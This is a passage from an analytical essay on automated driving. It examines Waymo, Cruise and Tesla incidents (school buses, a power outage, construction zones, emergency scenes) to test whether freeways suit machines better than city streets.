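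A driving system has to detect what is there, interpret it and respond. Koopman gives several examples of problems with interpretation. A stop sign means one thing on a fixed pole and another in a construction worker's hand. Near schools, a crossing guard's stop paddle means stop only when the guard holds it out, and the stop sign on a school bus applies only when it is swung out. A student may also wear a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. Detection can fail too. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble seeing people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had no rain or construction zones.

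More training data helps only slowly because there are so many kinds of odd scene. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds, and a car meets each one at random, on average once every 100 million miles. After collecting 100 million miles of data, a developer would still have missed about 37% of them (1/e), and its cars would meet one of the missing kinds about every 2,700 miles. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Koopman expects that edge cases will never run out.

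### Brooks's street examples

In his 2017 essay *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks collected examples from the narrow one-way streets of Cambridge, Massachusetts. When a stopped vehicle blocks such a street, the right response depends on why it has stopped. A gentle honk usually gets a texting driver moving, but it is rude if the driver is helping a frail person out of the car. A garbage truck will stop again every few yards, so the driver behind should take the first side street, but a delivery truck probably won't stop again soon, so it is better to wait.

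Brooks once reached a junction where roadworks had closed the only legal way out, and drove the wrong way down a one-way street to leave. The only notice of the closure was a small "No Entry" sign near the ground. Brooks also asks how an empty car would follow a police officer's gestures, tell an officer from a prankster, or let a tow truck take it away safely.

Brooks expected such scenes to keep driverless cars off ordinary streets for a very long time. That was too pessimistic, given how far Waymo's driverless cars have travelled on city streets. They can follow at least some police gestures. Hackaday describes a Waymo near a parade that eventually obeyed an officer's hand signals. There are also now procedures for towing and police stops, at least in California. The state requires companies to give emergency crews a way to override the car, and it lets police report a driverless car's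 traffic violations to its manufacturer. There is much less evidence on whether the cars honk when they should, or break a rule when they need to escape a dead end.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus turns the signals off. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began stopping or nearly stopping for these buses and then driving on too soon.

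Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles" such as buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. In the first known case, on 22 September, the car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus.

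These cars had detected the bus, since they stopped or slowed for it, but their software misinterpreted the situation. It applied a sensible rule about not blocking buses when a different rule took priority. The cars then carried out the wrong decision smoothly, and responding half a second sooner would have made no difference.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week that autumn, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. That rate is a poor measure of how the cars behave near school buses, because most of those miles had no stopped bus nearby and police don't witness every violation. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of stopped buses the cars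 met, which the recall report doesn't include. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but that figure isn't in the report either.

The violations continued after the update. Austin's school district counted 19 in the 2025–26 school year, and The Robot Report says five came after Waymo assured the district that new software would solve the problem. In one of the 19, a student was still in the road.

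A case from 12 January 2026 was caused instead by a remote worker's error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car sent remote assistance the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Stopping and sending the query were correct, and the worker's misinterpretation counts somewhat against the argument that machines are quicker but people are better at making sense of a scene.

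Five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved and one behind it. Human drivers clearly pass buses this way too, but one stop isn't enough to estimate how often, and NTSB was looking at this one because a driverless car was involved.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the December recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is hidden. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and NHTSA's evaluation stayed open for almost a year afterwards,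 so the rate could have fallen even though most of the incidents came later. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. The update evidently didn't end the violations, but how much it reduced them is unknown.

Koopman warns that retraining doesn't always correct a recurring mistake, and cites a Wired report that Austin's school district tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. Koopman speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions, making it hard for engineers to find which data would correct a mistake.

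### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm it was safe to go, and waited for a reply.

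For the first five hours, this caused no notable problems. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that requests far exceeded their usual volume at about 5 pm and answers slowed. Cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

| Waymo in the affected area, noon to 11 pm | |
| --- | --- |
| Cars that drove there at some point | 829 |
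| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 |
| Share of those stops that ended with the car driving on by itself | over 96% |

Only 829 cars were in the area, and they averaged about two long stops each, for a total of 1,593. Several accounts, including one from the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrongly reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made fewer than one long stop for every four signals they crossed. About 60 cars needed someone to come and move them.

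The cars detected the dark signals, had the right rule for them, and mostly interpreted the situation correctly. The failure was in the response, which depended on a person being free to answer. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

### How remote assistance becomes overloaded

At low speed, remote assistance can work well because the car can wait for an answer. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars in March 2026. That can be enough if the cars need help at different times. If each car needed help once an hour and each answer took a minute, about 50 of the 70 operators would be busy at any moment.

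During a power cut, many cars request help at once. Suppose that 800 cars each need help with a signal after every three minutes of driving, and that all 70 operators do nothing but answer these requests. The operators can answer 70 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 11 minutes and spends eight of those minutes stopped. These request rates are also invented, and the real ones would depend on how often the cars' software was uncertain. But a small increase in uncertainty across a whole fleet can overwhelm operators who keep up easily on a normal day.

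The delays can also spread from one car to another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't request help.

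Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of them. This is probably better than hiring enough people to handle the worst day of the year, but it gives people fewer chances to correct the cars.

Koopman argues that remote assistance is safe only if the car detects when it needs to ask for help, and the worker understands the scene, has enough time and control to resolve it, and gives the right answer. The staff ran out of time during the power cut, and the worker in Michigan gave the wrong answer. The cars that passed school buses because their software determined that they were in the way apparently didn't detect that they needed to ask for help.

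### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Two years earlier, a robotaxi had acted before remote staff could help. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a car run by General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, and fled. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate its car's actions, found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

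The car hit the pedestrian and stopped within about two seconds. But its software had classified the collision as a side impact, for which the planned response was to pull over out of traffic. A positioning error also kept the software from registering that the car was already in the lane next to the curb. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car drove on for about 6 metres at 7.7 mph with her underneath. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never identified them. The car stopped because her body had caused a wheel-sensor fault, according to The Autopian.

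Detection was good before the impact but poor after it. The worst error was misinterpreting the impact, because pulling over is reasonable after a minor side collision but dangerous when someone is under the car. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have known some kind of impact had happened. That finding carries some weight because Cruise was paying for Exponent's work.

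One remote worker saw the pedestrian land on the hood and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. At 7.7 mph, a car covers 6 metres in about two seconds, far less than the tens of seconds that Koopman thinks a remote worker may need. So low speed gives people time to help only if the car stays where it is.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise said one reason was that it hadn't told officials the next morning that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, many of its leaders lost their jobs, and it cut its workforce by 24%, as Koopman (2024) recounts. A single crash can't show how often such crashes would happen, and the first driver, a human, caused this one.

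### Emergency scenes

Stopping is usually the safe choice for an automated car that can't interpret a scene on a slow street, but at a fire a stopped car may block an ambulance. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that city transport and fire officials had documented dozens of cases in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly and held up traffic before California approved Waymo's commercial service in San Francisco in August 2023. Some cars failed to stop when they should have. Hackaday describes a Cruise car that nearly ran over fire hoses and stopped only after a firefighter smashed its windscreen. It isn't clear whether the car failed to detect the hoses or detected them and misjudged them.

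Human drivers also block fire engines, and none of these counts comes with a comparable figure for human drivers. But a firefighter can usually get a human driver to move with a shout or a wave. Slides in the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) argue that eye contact, simple gestures and conversation on the spot are much faster than going through a company's remote staff. So even if driverless cars block emergency crews no more often than human drivers do, each blockage may last longer.

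The SFCTA counts at least three Waymos that directly hindered emergency services during the power cut. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline served as a backup for remote assistance, but both were overloaded during the same emergency.

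California adopted new rules in April 2026. They partly carry out a state law from 2024, so concern about emergency scenes was older than the power cut. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main requirements:

- Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.
- Local officials can declare an electronic no-go zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of the message.
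- Remote staff must meet standards for training and qualifications.
- Companies must report when their cars become immobilised.

With the no-go zone, a car doesn't have to interpret a fire scene, because an official has already done so. The zone can't help in the first minutes, before anyone has declared it, or in places where officials don't expect trouble.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio park. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, and one drove over a lit firework with passengers aboard, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The mayor then wrote to the state asking for tighter rules. By the end of the month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from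 blocking emergency crews.

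## Incident reports from freeways and other fast roads

Waymo wasn't offering freeway rides to the public when its cars clogged the Presidio in July 2026. It had stopped them in May, after its cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in just over five weeks. It resumed the rides at the end of July and stopped them again in November, after three more cars entered a closure. A coned-off freeway lane combines fast traffic with a scene that is hard to interpret, so these failures directly test the argument's third claim, that freeway hazards mostly require fast reactions, and its fourth, that scenes needing interpretation occur mostly at low speed.

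| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars or events | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 5 November | Route 101 near Burlingame | 3 | Entered an active construction closure |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | 1 | Tried to get past police cars holding back traffic |

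### Closed ramps and coned lanes

Waymo described the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. The road authorities had planned these closures, so a car with an up-to-date map wouldn't have needed to read the signs. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes that improved the cars' awareness of and response to closures.

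If these were ordinary on-ramps from city streets, the cars probably passed the signs at street speed, with plenty of time to stop. The mistake would then have happened on a slower road, before the cars were in danger at freeway speed.

In the Bay Area failure in May, by contrast, seven cars drove between the cones that closed the adjacent lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 that month when it reached a construction zone. The car went through the cones and then sped up, and police followed it, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

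Cones close a lane because drivers treat them as a continuous line. The gaps between them are wide enough for a car, so a system that looks only for free space will detect room to pass through. The lane beyond the cones is often empty, and on a freeway an empty lane is normally a good place to speed up. The acceleration Slade described makes sense if the software had not recognised the closure.

### How avoiding one hazard can lead into another

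Waymo told NHTSA that the cause was the software failing to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Those hazards might have been debris, a slow truck or a car drifting out of its lane.

Driving software commonly compares several possible paths and picks the one with the lowest score, which is roughly the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. If staying in the lane carries a 1% chance of hitting something, and the developers rate such a collision at 100, staying scores 1. The score for entering the coned lane is the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, multiplied by a penalty for entering a closed lane.

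| | Estimated probability that the lane is closed | Penalty | Cost of entering | Cost of staying | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original software | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | Enters |
| Better recognition | 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | Stays |
| Higher penalty | 30% | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | Stays |

Either change would fix this case. The numbers are invented and Waymo's software is more complicated, but the example shows how poor recognition and poor ranking of hazards can combine.

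Developers can't simply make the penalty very large, because an empty coned lane may be the best place to go when a truck swerves across. If staying in the lane carries a 50% chance of a collision, staying has an expected penalty of 50. With a penalty of 200 and a 30% estimate, entering the coned lane would have an expected penalty of 60, so the car would stay and risk the crash.

This complicates the argument about freeways, which depends on automated cars being ready to avoid hazards. On 18 May, that readiness may have sent cars towards road workers, and faster reactions would only have got the cars there sooner. Before swerving into an empty lane, a car also needs to establish that the lane is open.

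### The remedy and the summer restart

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. On 8 June, it decided to recall the software in all 3,871 vehicles able to drive on freeways without a human driver. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) noted that this was the company's second recall in just over a month.

The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in the same circumstances. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures beforehand and let remote staff do more to help a car that has entered one.

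Slowing down may be the most valuable of these changes. With Schoettle's half-second response time on a dry road, a machine stops in 68 metres from 65 mph and 36 metres from 45 mph. The 32-metre difference is about what the machine gains at 65 mph by reacting 1.1 seconds sooner than a human. Slowing down also gives the car more time to interpret the cones and remote staff more time to help. But the car slows only if it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so it would lose this protection too if it completely failed to recognise the zone.

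Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last car received the new software. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that freeway routes returned on 29 July, first in Phoenix and only for customers whom Waymo had approved. Both dates are probably right. In NewsRadio WFLA's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson spoke in late July of "welcoming riders" again, which suggests that the cars had driven on freeways without public passengers for the previous five weeks.

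Waymo said that service would resume everywhere, "including areas with construction", according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. Engadget adds that Waymo might still route a car off the freeway for reasons known ahead of time. So the company was relying partly on planning around closures and partly on the cars' ability to recognise closures it hadn't planned for.

### The November failures

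Fourteen weeks after public rides resumed, three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said this happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). It is unclear whether the fault Waymo had tried to fix caused the new incident. The fix was inadequate if the cars drove between cones again. If they entered some other way, it may have worked in scenes the engineers anticipated but failed in a new one, as one would expect from Koopman's view of edge cases.

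The next day, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280, a routine manoeuvre in which patrol cars slow and hold back traffic while somebody clears debris from the road. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a Waymo that approached the stopped line, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the car returned to the queue.

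I-280 is a freeway, but traffic there had stopped, so the scene was much more like the one with the police officer at the stop sign than like a car braking hard at 70 mph. The driver had to understand that the police wanted everyone to wait, even though there was room to pass. An extra half second of reaction time wouldn't have mattered. The software remedy may not have applied here, because Waymo said its improved response to emergency vehicles works when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone.

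### California's order and the nationwide pause

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It found that the service posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment present (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

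To return to California freeways, Waymo must give the DMV enough evidence that its cars recognise roadworks, emergency vehicles and other road hazards and handle them safely, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). These conditions are mostly about how the cars interpret what is on the road. The DMV has given no timetable, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Anderson (2026) was still covering the pause on 20 November in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.*, and there were no reports of a return by early December.

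Waymo replied that the November events caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The spring events also caused none, according to NewsRadio WFLA. This is weak evidence that the incursions were safe, because if one incursion in ten led to a collision, there would still be about a 19% chance of 16 in a row without one. The real risk could be much lower than one in ten, and it probably depends on how many people are working in the zone and how close they are to the open lanes.

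The 16 incursions happened on only four days. A confusing closure will mislead some human drivers and not others, but Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a scene that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. If Waymo had detected the first incursion on each of those days and immediately taken all its cars in that area off the freeway, it could have prevented up to 12 of the 16, though some of the cars may have been too close together for that to work.

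Waymo has a much lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, but the human benchmark comes from surface streets, so the comparison doesn't settle how safe Waymo is on freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, so miles driven with older versions may be weak evidence about the current one. For the same reason, a later version could handle construction zones much better than the one that failed in November.

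### The flooded road

Another 2026 recall involved a road with a 40 mph limit, faster than most city streets but slower than a freeway. On 20 April an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of the road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept driving.

The car had already detected the water and begun to slow, and under Schoettle's assumptions for a wet road, a machine can stop from 40 mph in 54 metres, so slow reactions don't explain this incident. Slowing is a sensible first response to most uncertain hazards because it gives the car more time to assess them. But the car has to stop if it remains uncertain, and this car didn't stop.

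Waymo said the defect occurred on "higher speed roadways", where its cars might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. A plausible explanation is that the developers had set a higher threshold for stopping on fast roads because a full stop there risks a rear-end crash. If so, the flood case resembles the coned lanes, because the software gave too much weight to one danger and too little to another in both cases.

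The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report on 6 May. Narrowing the domain works without improving how the car responds to floodwater, but only where somebody can predict the flood.

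### Driver assistance and stopped vehicles

Cars with driver assistance were running into large, visible obstacles on fast roads years before Waymo sold freeway rides. In January 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, was following another vehicle on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. That vehicle changed lanes, revealing a fire truck parked at an earlier crash. The NTSB found that the Tesla then sped up and hit the truck at about 31 mph. It had sped up because it no longer had a vehicle to follow and its set speed was higher. Two Florida crashes, in 2016 and 2019, happened on highways with crossing traffic, not freeways. In each, a Tesla on Autopilot going about 70 mph struck a trailer that was crossing the road. Neither the car nor the driver braked, and the driver died.

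Radar measures closing speed directly, which should help an automated system respond to a stopped vehicle on a fast road, but it also picks up echoes from bridges, signs and parked cars. A system that braked for all of them would be unusable, so developers of early systems made their software discount many stationary echoes. This reduced false alarms, but the software sometimes ignored a real stopped truck.

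NHTSA began investigating Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes in 2021, and by June 2022 it had identified 16 in which a Tesla struck emergency or road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 70 mph a car travels 250 metres in that time, more than three times the distance an automated car needs to stop, so neither the driver nor the computer needed fast reflexes.

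Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, mainly to strengthen the checks that drivers were paying attention. Stronger checks could help drivers catch the system's mistakes, but they didn't make the system better at recognising a fire truck. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the recall had worked. It opened the same kind of investigation in November 2026 about Waymo and school buses.

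These crashes are weak evidence about Waymo's driverless taxis, which use lidar as well as radar and cameras and don't depend on a human to watch the road. They are better evidence against the third claim, because even avoiding a stopped vehicle takes more than a fast reaction. The system must also identify the echo as a vehicle and determine that it is in the way.

### Slow reactions and slow interpretation

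Quick reactions should be valuable on all of the roads where these failures happened, except I-280. But there is no sign that any of the cars recognised the danger, chose the right response and then carried it out too late.

Some of the cars may still have interpreted the scene too slowly. Suppose that a closure comes into view 150 metres ahead and the software needs six seconds to interpret the cones, signs and parked trucks confidently. A car travelling at 25 mph has 13 seconds before it reaches the closure, but a car at 65 mph has only five, so it enters the closed lane before the software has finished. If this happened in May, then higher speed made the failure more likely, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. Waymo's stated causes are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it.

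A selection effect partly supports the argument. If machines already react fast enough, most of their remaining failures should come from misinterpreting scenes, wherever they drive. Waymo's incidents on streets and freeways fit that pattern. But in that case, freeways suit machines better only if strange scenes are rare there, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth claim.

FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo says its cars navigate more than 10,000 construction zones a day. That would be at least 380,000 zones over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. With 13 known failures in that period, the rate was roughly one failure per 29,000 zones. The zone count probably includes streets, where Waymo does most of its driving, so the failure rate on freeways alone was probably much higher.

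Another estimate uses mileage. Waymo was driving about 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, or 19 million in those 38 days. That works out to one incursion per 150,000 freeway miles if a tenth of those miles were on freeways, or one per 490,000 if a third were. The restrictions after 20 April reduced freeway driving for part of the period, which would make the true rate higher.

For comparison, police cited Waymo for passing school buses about once per 1.2 million miles in autumn 2025. The two rates are measured differently, since a citation requires a police officer or a camera. City streets also produce many other mistakes of interpretation. It therefore remains unclear which kind of road produces more of them per mile. But strange scenes aren't confined to slow streets, and I don't think the fourth claim holds in the strong form the argument needs.

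### Crashes that quick reactions prevented

Incident reports leave out the crashes that fast reactions prevented. Waymo had driven "millions of miles" on freeways with employees and guests before offering freeway rides to customers, according to *Taking riders further safely with freeways* (2025). At the Phoenix rate of 0.7 injury crashes per million freeway miles, human drivers would have three or four such crashes in five million miles. Waymo's cars have therefore probably avoided some freeway crashes that people would have had. Quick braking might explain this, but so might keeping a safe distance, obeying the speed limit or not being distracted by a phone.

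Well-documented cases of an automated car preventing or lessening a crash on a freeway are hard to find. A convincing case would need a log from the car showing when the hazard appeared and when the car responded, and a simulation of an attentive human driver starting from the same position and speed. Waymo published an estimate of this kind for the incident involving a child in Santa Monica, but its car was travelling at 17 mph.

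The most informative case would be a stationary hazard that comes into view 60 to 110 metres ahead of a car travelling at 70 mph, for example when a truck changes lanes and reveals a broken-down car. Reacting a second sooner makes the most difference at that distance. The log would also need to cover the seconds after the manoeuvre, in case the car swerved into a closed lane or braked so hard that the driver behind hit it.

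## What developers and regulators chose to do first

Developers hold most of the logs that could supply examples of fast reactions and unusual scenes, but they publish few of them. Their choice of where to drive first is indirect evidence of which roads they expected to be harder, because a company that misjudges this can lose its permits or kill somebody.

Developers started with freeways when a human was supervising the car. By 2013, Google's project, which later became Waymo, had a system that could drive on freeways while an employee watched. Lee notes that many other projects, including Tesla's, also tried freeways before surface streets. When Waymo removed the human supervisor, it started with surface streets before moving to freeways.

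| Date | Waymo's progress |
| --- | --- |
| By 2013 | Supervised driving on freeways |
| 2020 | Driverless taxi service opens on ordinary streets |
| January 2024 | Driverless freeway trips for employees in Phoenix |
| January 2025 | The same for employees in Los Angeles |
| November 2025 | Freeway trips for the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area |

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that Waymo didn't say when paying passengers would follow its employees onto the city's freeways. They followed about ten months later, but Waymo still expanded slowly. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas before the November 2026 pause.

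Waymo had good commercial reasons to offer freeway rides soon. Lee describes a 2023 race across Phoenix in which a Tesla took Interstate 10 and finished a 21-mile trip in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo kept to surface streets and took nearly 55. Waymo said that using a freeway could make the trip from Phoenix's airport to northern Scottsdale 50% faster. A taxi that takes twice as long per trip can make only about half as many trips in a day. If driverless freeway driving had been easy, Waymo would probably have offered it years earlier.

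### Easy to learn, hard to master

eWeek reports that Dolgov was talking about driving without a human backup "and at scale" when he called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master".

Most freeway miles are simple enough that a developer can quickly build a system that looks impressive. If a car met a situation it couldn't handle once every 1,000 freeway miles, its supervisor would have to step in about once in 15 hours of driving, and might describe the system as nearly finished. Without the supervisor, each of those situations could end in a crash. Waymo's fleet drove roughly half a million miles a day in the first half of 2026. If a tenth of those miles were on freeways, a fleet of such cars would meet 50 situations a day that they couldn't handle.

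Finding the remaining faults takes a long time because serious events are rare. Human drivers in Phoenix have an injury crash about once every 1.4 million freeway miles. One test car would take two and a half years to drive that far nonstop at 65 mph. A team that has driven 10,000 freeway miles without a problem can be 95% confident only that problems occur less than about once every 3,300 miles. Proving that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes many millions more miles.

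The rarity of dangerous moments on freeways can't fully explain why freeway driving came later. Human drivers have about as many injury crashes per hour on freeways as on low-speed streets, and a company pays its test drivers by the hour. An hour of freeway testing may therefore produce nearly as many dangerous moments as an hour in town. Freeways and low-speed streets differ more in how bad each mistake can be and in what the car can do after something goes wrong.

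*Why Autonomous Trucks Are Harder Than Everyone Expected* (George, 2024) reports an interview in which Chris Urmson, who worked on Google's cars before co-founding Aurora, compared the two kinds of road. Urmson agreed that a city has more to interact with, but said a vehicle at 15 mph can stop within 15 feet, while one on a freeway needs 150 to 200 metres. The 15-foot figure is optimistic, since it allows a car only about a quarter of a second to respond before full braking. The freeway figure implies a truck that brakes at about 3 m/s², more gently than the 5 m/s² assumed earlier for a loaded truck. At 70 mph, the 70,000-pound truck he had in mind carries about 125 times as much kinetic energy as a two-tonne car at 25 mph.

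### Where a car can go when it can't continue

On city streets, stopping is an acceptable response to many problems. Waymo (2023) said that some novel situations may require its car to slow down or stop, and that the car now resolves the vast majority of these events without assistance. A car on a freeway can in principle also slow down or stop, but both are harder there.

| Option | At 20 mph on a street | At 70 mph on a freeway |
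| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop in the lane | A driver behind needs 19 m to stop | A driver behind needs 112 m to stop |
| Pull over to the side | Needs a free space at the curb | May need to cross several lanes, and needs a clear shoulder |
| Leave the road | A corner 100 m away takes 11 s to reach | An exit a mile away takes 51 s to reach |
| Ask remote staff and keep driving for 10 s | Covers 89 m | Covers 313 m |

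The stopping distances use Schoettle's dry-road figures for an alert human, but even an alert driver may not realise at once that the car ahead has stopped. The risk of a crash also depends on how many drivers approach the stopped car. A busy freeway lane might carry 1,500 vehicles an hour, so about 50 would come up behind a car that stood there for two minutes. If one driver in 1,000 failed to react in time, the chance of a crash would be about 5%. On a street with 100 vehicles an hour, three or four drivers would arrive in those two minutes, and they would be going more slowly.

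Asking remote staff for help works best when the car has already stopped. At 70 mph, a car covers nearly a kilometre during a 30-second wait for an answer. Slowing to 45 mph cuts the distance covered in ten seconds to 201 metres, but leaves the car 25 mph slower than the traffic around it. In most cases, the car would pass whatever prompted the question before the answer arrived.

The shoulder and the next exit are better places to stop if the car can still drive properly. A car with a dirty sensor, or one heading for bad weather, can usually drive another mile. A car that can't locate its lane or interpret the cones directly ahead may not be able to change lanes safely, and roadworks may have closed the shoulder. To remove the driver from a freeway car, a developer therefore has to build a system that keeps driving safely for up to a minute after a fault, whereas on a street the system may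 need only a few seconds.

### Trucks that began on freeways

Trucks are the main example of vehicles that began driverless operation on freeways. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) charts driverless miles from April 2025, about seven months before Waymo sold its first freeway rides. Aurora's trucks carry freight on long routes that start in Texas, mostly on freeways.

When Aurora began testing there, it said it would start with trucking because that business had the biggest market, the best balance of revenue and cost, and the least demanding service standards. It didn't claim that freeways were easier or that a computer's quick reactions suited them. Aurora probably considered the service standards less demanding because freight can wait in a depot until fog clears, while a passenger may have a flight to catch. Trucking companies can also keep to a few routes they know well, unlike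 taxis, which have to go where customers ask.

Urmson used the word "ill-informed" for companies that had chosen trucking because freeways are straight and not much happens there. The companies' record supports him. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Starsky Robotics and Locomation shut down, another company bought Embark after its value collapsed, and Waymo and Uber gave up their truck programmes. Kodiak turned from interstates to hauling sand for oil and gas wells in more confined settings. By October 2026, its founder was talking about prioritising highways, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). Many robotaxi companies failed too, but Paxton judges that the truck companies failed even more dramatically.

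A fallback stop is also harder for a truck. Paxton points out that a disabled truck can block several lanes, and that the law requires somebody to put out flares or similar warnings, which is impossible with nobody aboard to do it. This requirement became a major obstacle for Aurora.

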